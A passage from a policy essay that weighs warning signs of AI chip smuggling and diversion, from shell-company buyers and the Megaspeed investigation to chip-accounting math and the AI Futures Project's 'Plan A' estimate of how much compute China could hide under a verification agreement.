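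An honest builder may order chips long before the site has power, because transformers can take years to arrive. If 10 percent of honest buyers cannot confirm their power supply when they order, the ratio is only 4, so a supplier learns more by checking again just before delivery. BIS recommends a written statement from the data center and, as a best practice, a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor. A written statement offers little protection against a buyer who is willing to lie.

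Flags 4, 5 and 8 often all appear because the buyer is a shell company, so multiplying their likelihood ratios to get 400 overstates the evidence. If 30 percent of diverting buyers and 1 percent of honest ones show all three flags, the combined ratio is 30. These honest buyers would mostly be new cloud companies without a proper office.

Recent prosecutions fit these signs. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Tampa company with a real estate name that collected $3.89 million from China for Nvidia chips, and a Texas company that a federal prosecutor said had "virtually no assets or resources". But careless smugglers are probably easier to catch, so these cases may overstate how often buyers who divert chips look like shell companies.

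Megaspeed's case shows how a larger buyer could avoid the most telling warning sign, because the company had real data centers. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 of its chips there, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, which left some 50,000 unaccounted for. A letter from Senator Cotton's office describes near-empty Megaspeed offices and a Malaysian data center where American officials found restricted chips still in boxes. Those chips could have been stored until a building was ready or until they could be sent to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in November that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation. The Commerce Department had opened its own inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

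Chinese ownership is weaker evidence of hidden compute than it sounds, because Chinese-owned firms also run ordinary businesses. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned customers in the United States. According to FDD (2026), later Commerce Department guidance lets firms that bought controlled computing equipment without a license keep using it until further notice. While that guidance applies, having the equipment without a license is poor evidence that a firm intends to hide anything.

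### Chips bought before anyone is watching

All of these methods look for a suspicious buyer or route. They fail when a well-known company buys chips openly for ordinary use and a government later takes some of them for a secret project. The order is the same whether or not the government does this, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the transfer happens before an agreement requires owners to declare their chips, there may be no record of it.

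Companies have already bought hardware ahead of a known deadline. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted chip components, including high-bandwidth memory, before export controls took effect.

Inspectors could compare the number of chips a company bought with the number it can show them. Some will be missing for innocent reasons, such as breakage, resale or bad records. Suppose honest companies cannot account for 2 percent of their chips on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A company that has also diverted 1 percent would typically be missing 3 percent, and under a normal distribution that result is only about 1.6 times as likely with a diversion as without one. A company that diverted 3 percent would typically be missing 5 percent, which is about 90 times as likely with the diversion as without it. Diversions of a small share of a company's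 chips are therefore the hardest to detect, even when they involve many chips, such as 10,000 out of a million.

*Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement in which the United States and China control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centers the other side can audit. For the scenario, the group estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent, assuming that a competent Chinese effort began a year before the agreement and that the United States carried out its side well.

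The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario uses about 500,000, three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the group expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to conceal, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest. The group calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

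The estimate depends heavily on American competence, which the smuggling figures give reason to doubt. If Epoch AI's median is right, at least 360,000 smuggled H100-equivalents had escaped public notice by the end of 2025. That is between 1.5 and 2 percent of the world total, above the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is inexact because those chips are scattered among many private owners, and an inspection regime with access to sales records would find more than journalists do. Still, sales records lead only to the first buyer, and in the Supermicro case prosecutors say that buyer was a front.

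American officials might notice a diversion within the range without having "unambiguous evidence" of it, since they could see signs with a combined likelihood ratio of 10 and still lack proof. But they would face the same ambiguity if China had diverted nothing, because a search that finds 98.5 percent of the chips leaves 1.5 percent missing either way.

Another objection is that a secret project's share of computing power may understate what it could do. Better training methods spread easily, especially under an agreement that makes research open, and a hidden project could use them without buying anything. The AI Futures Project answers that the agreement should favor progress from more computing power, which the hidden project cannot copy. Its forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and still consider the question very uncertain.

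Diverted chips still have to be installed somewhere, and preparing a site involves purchases. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw a little over 400 MW, which a government could spread across about 40 sites of 10 MW each. The power and cooling equipment at these sites would look like that of an ordinary data center.
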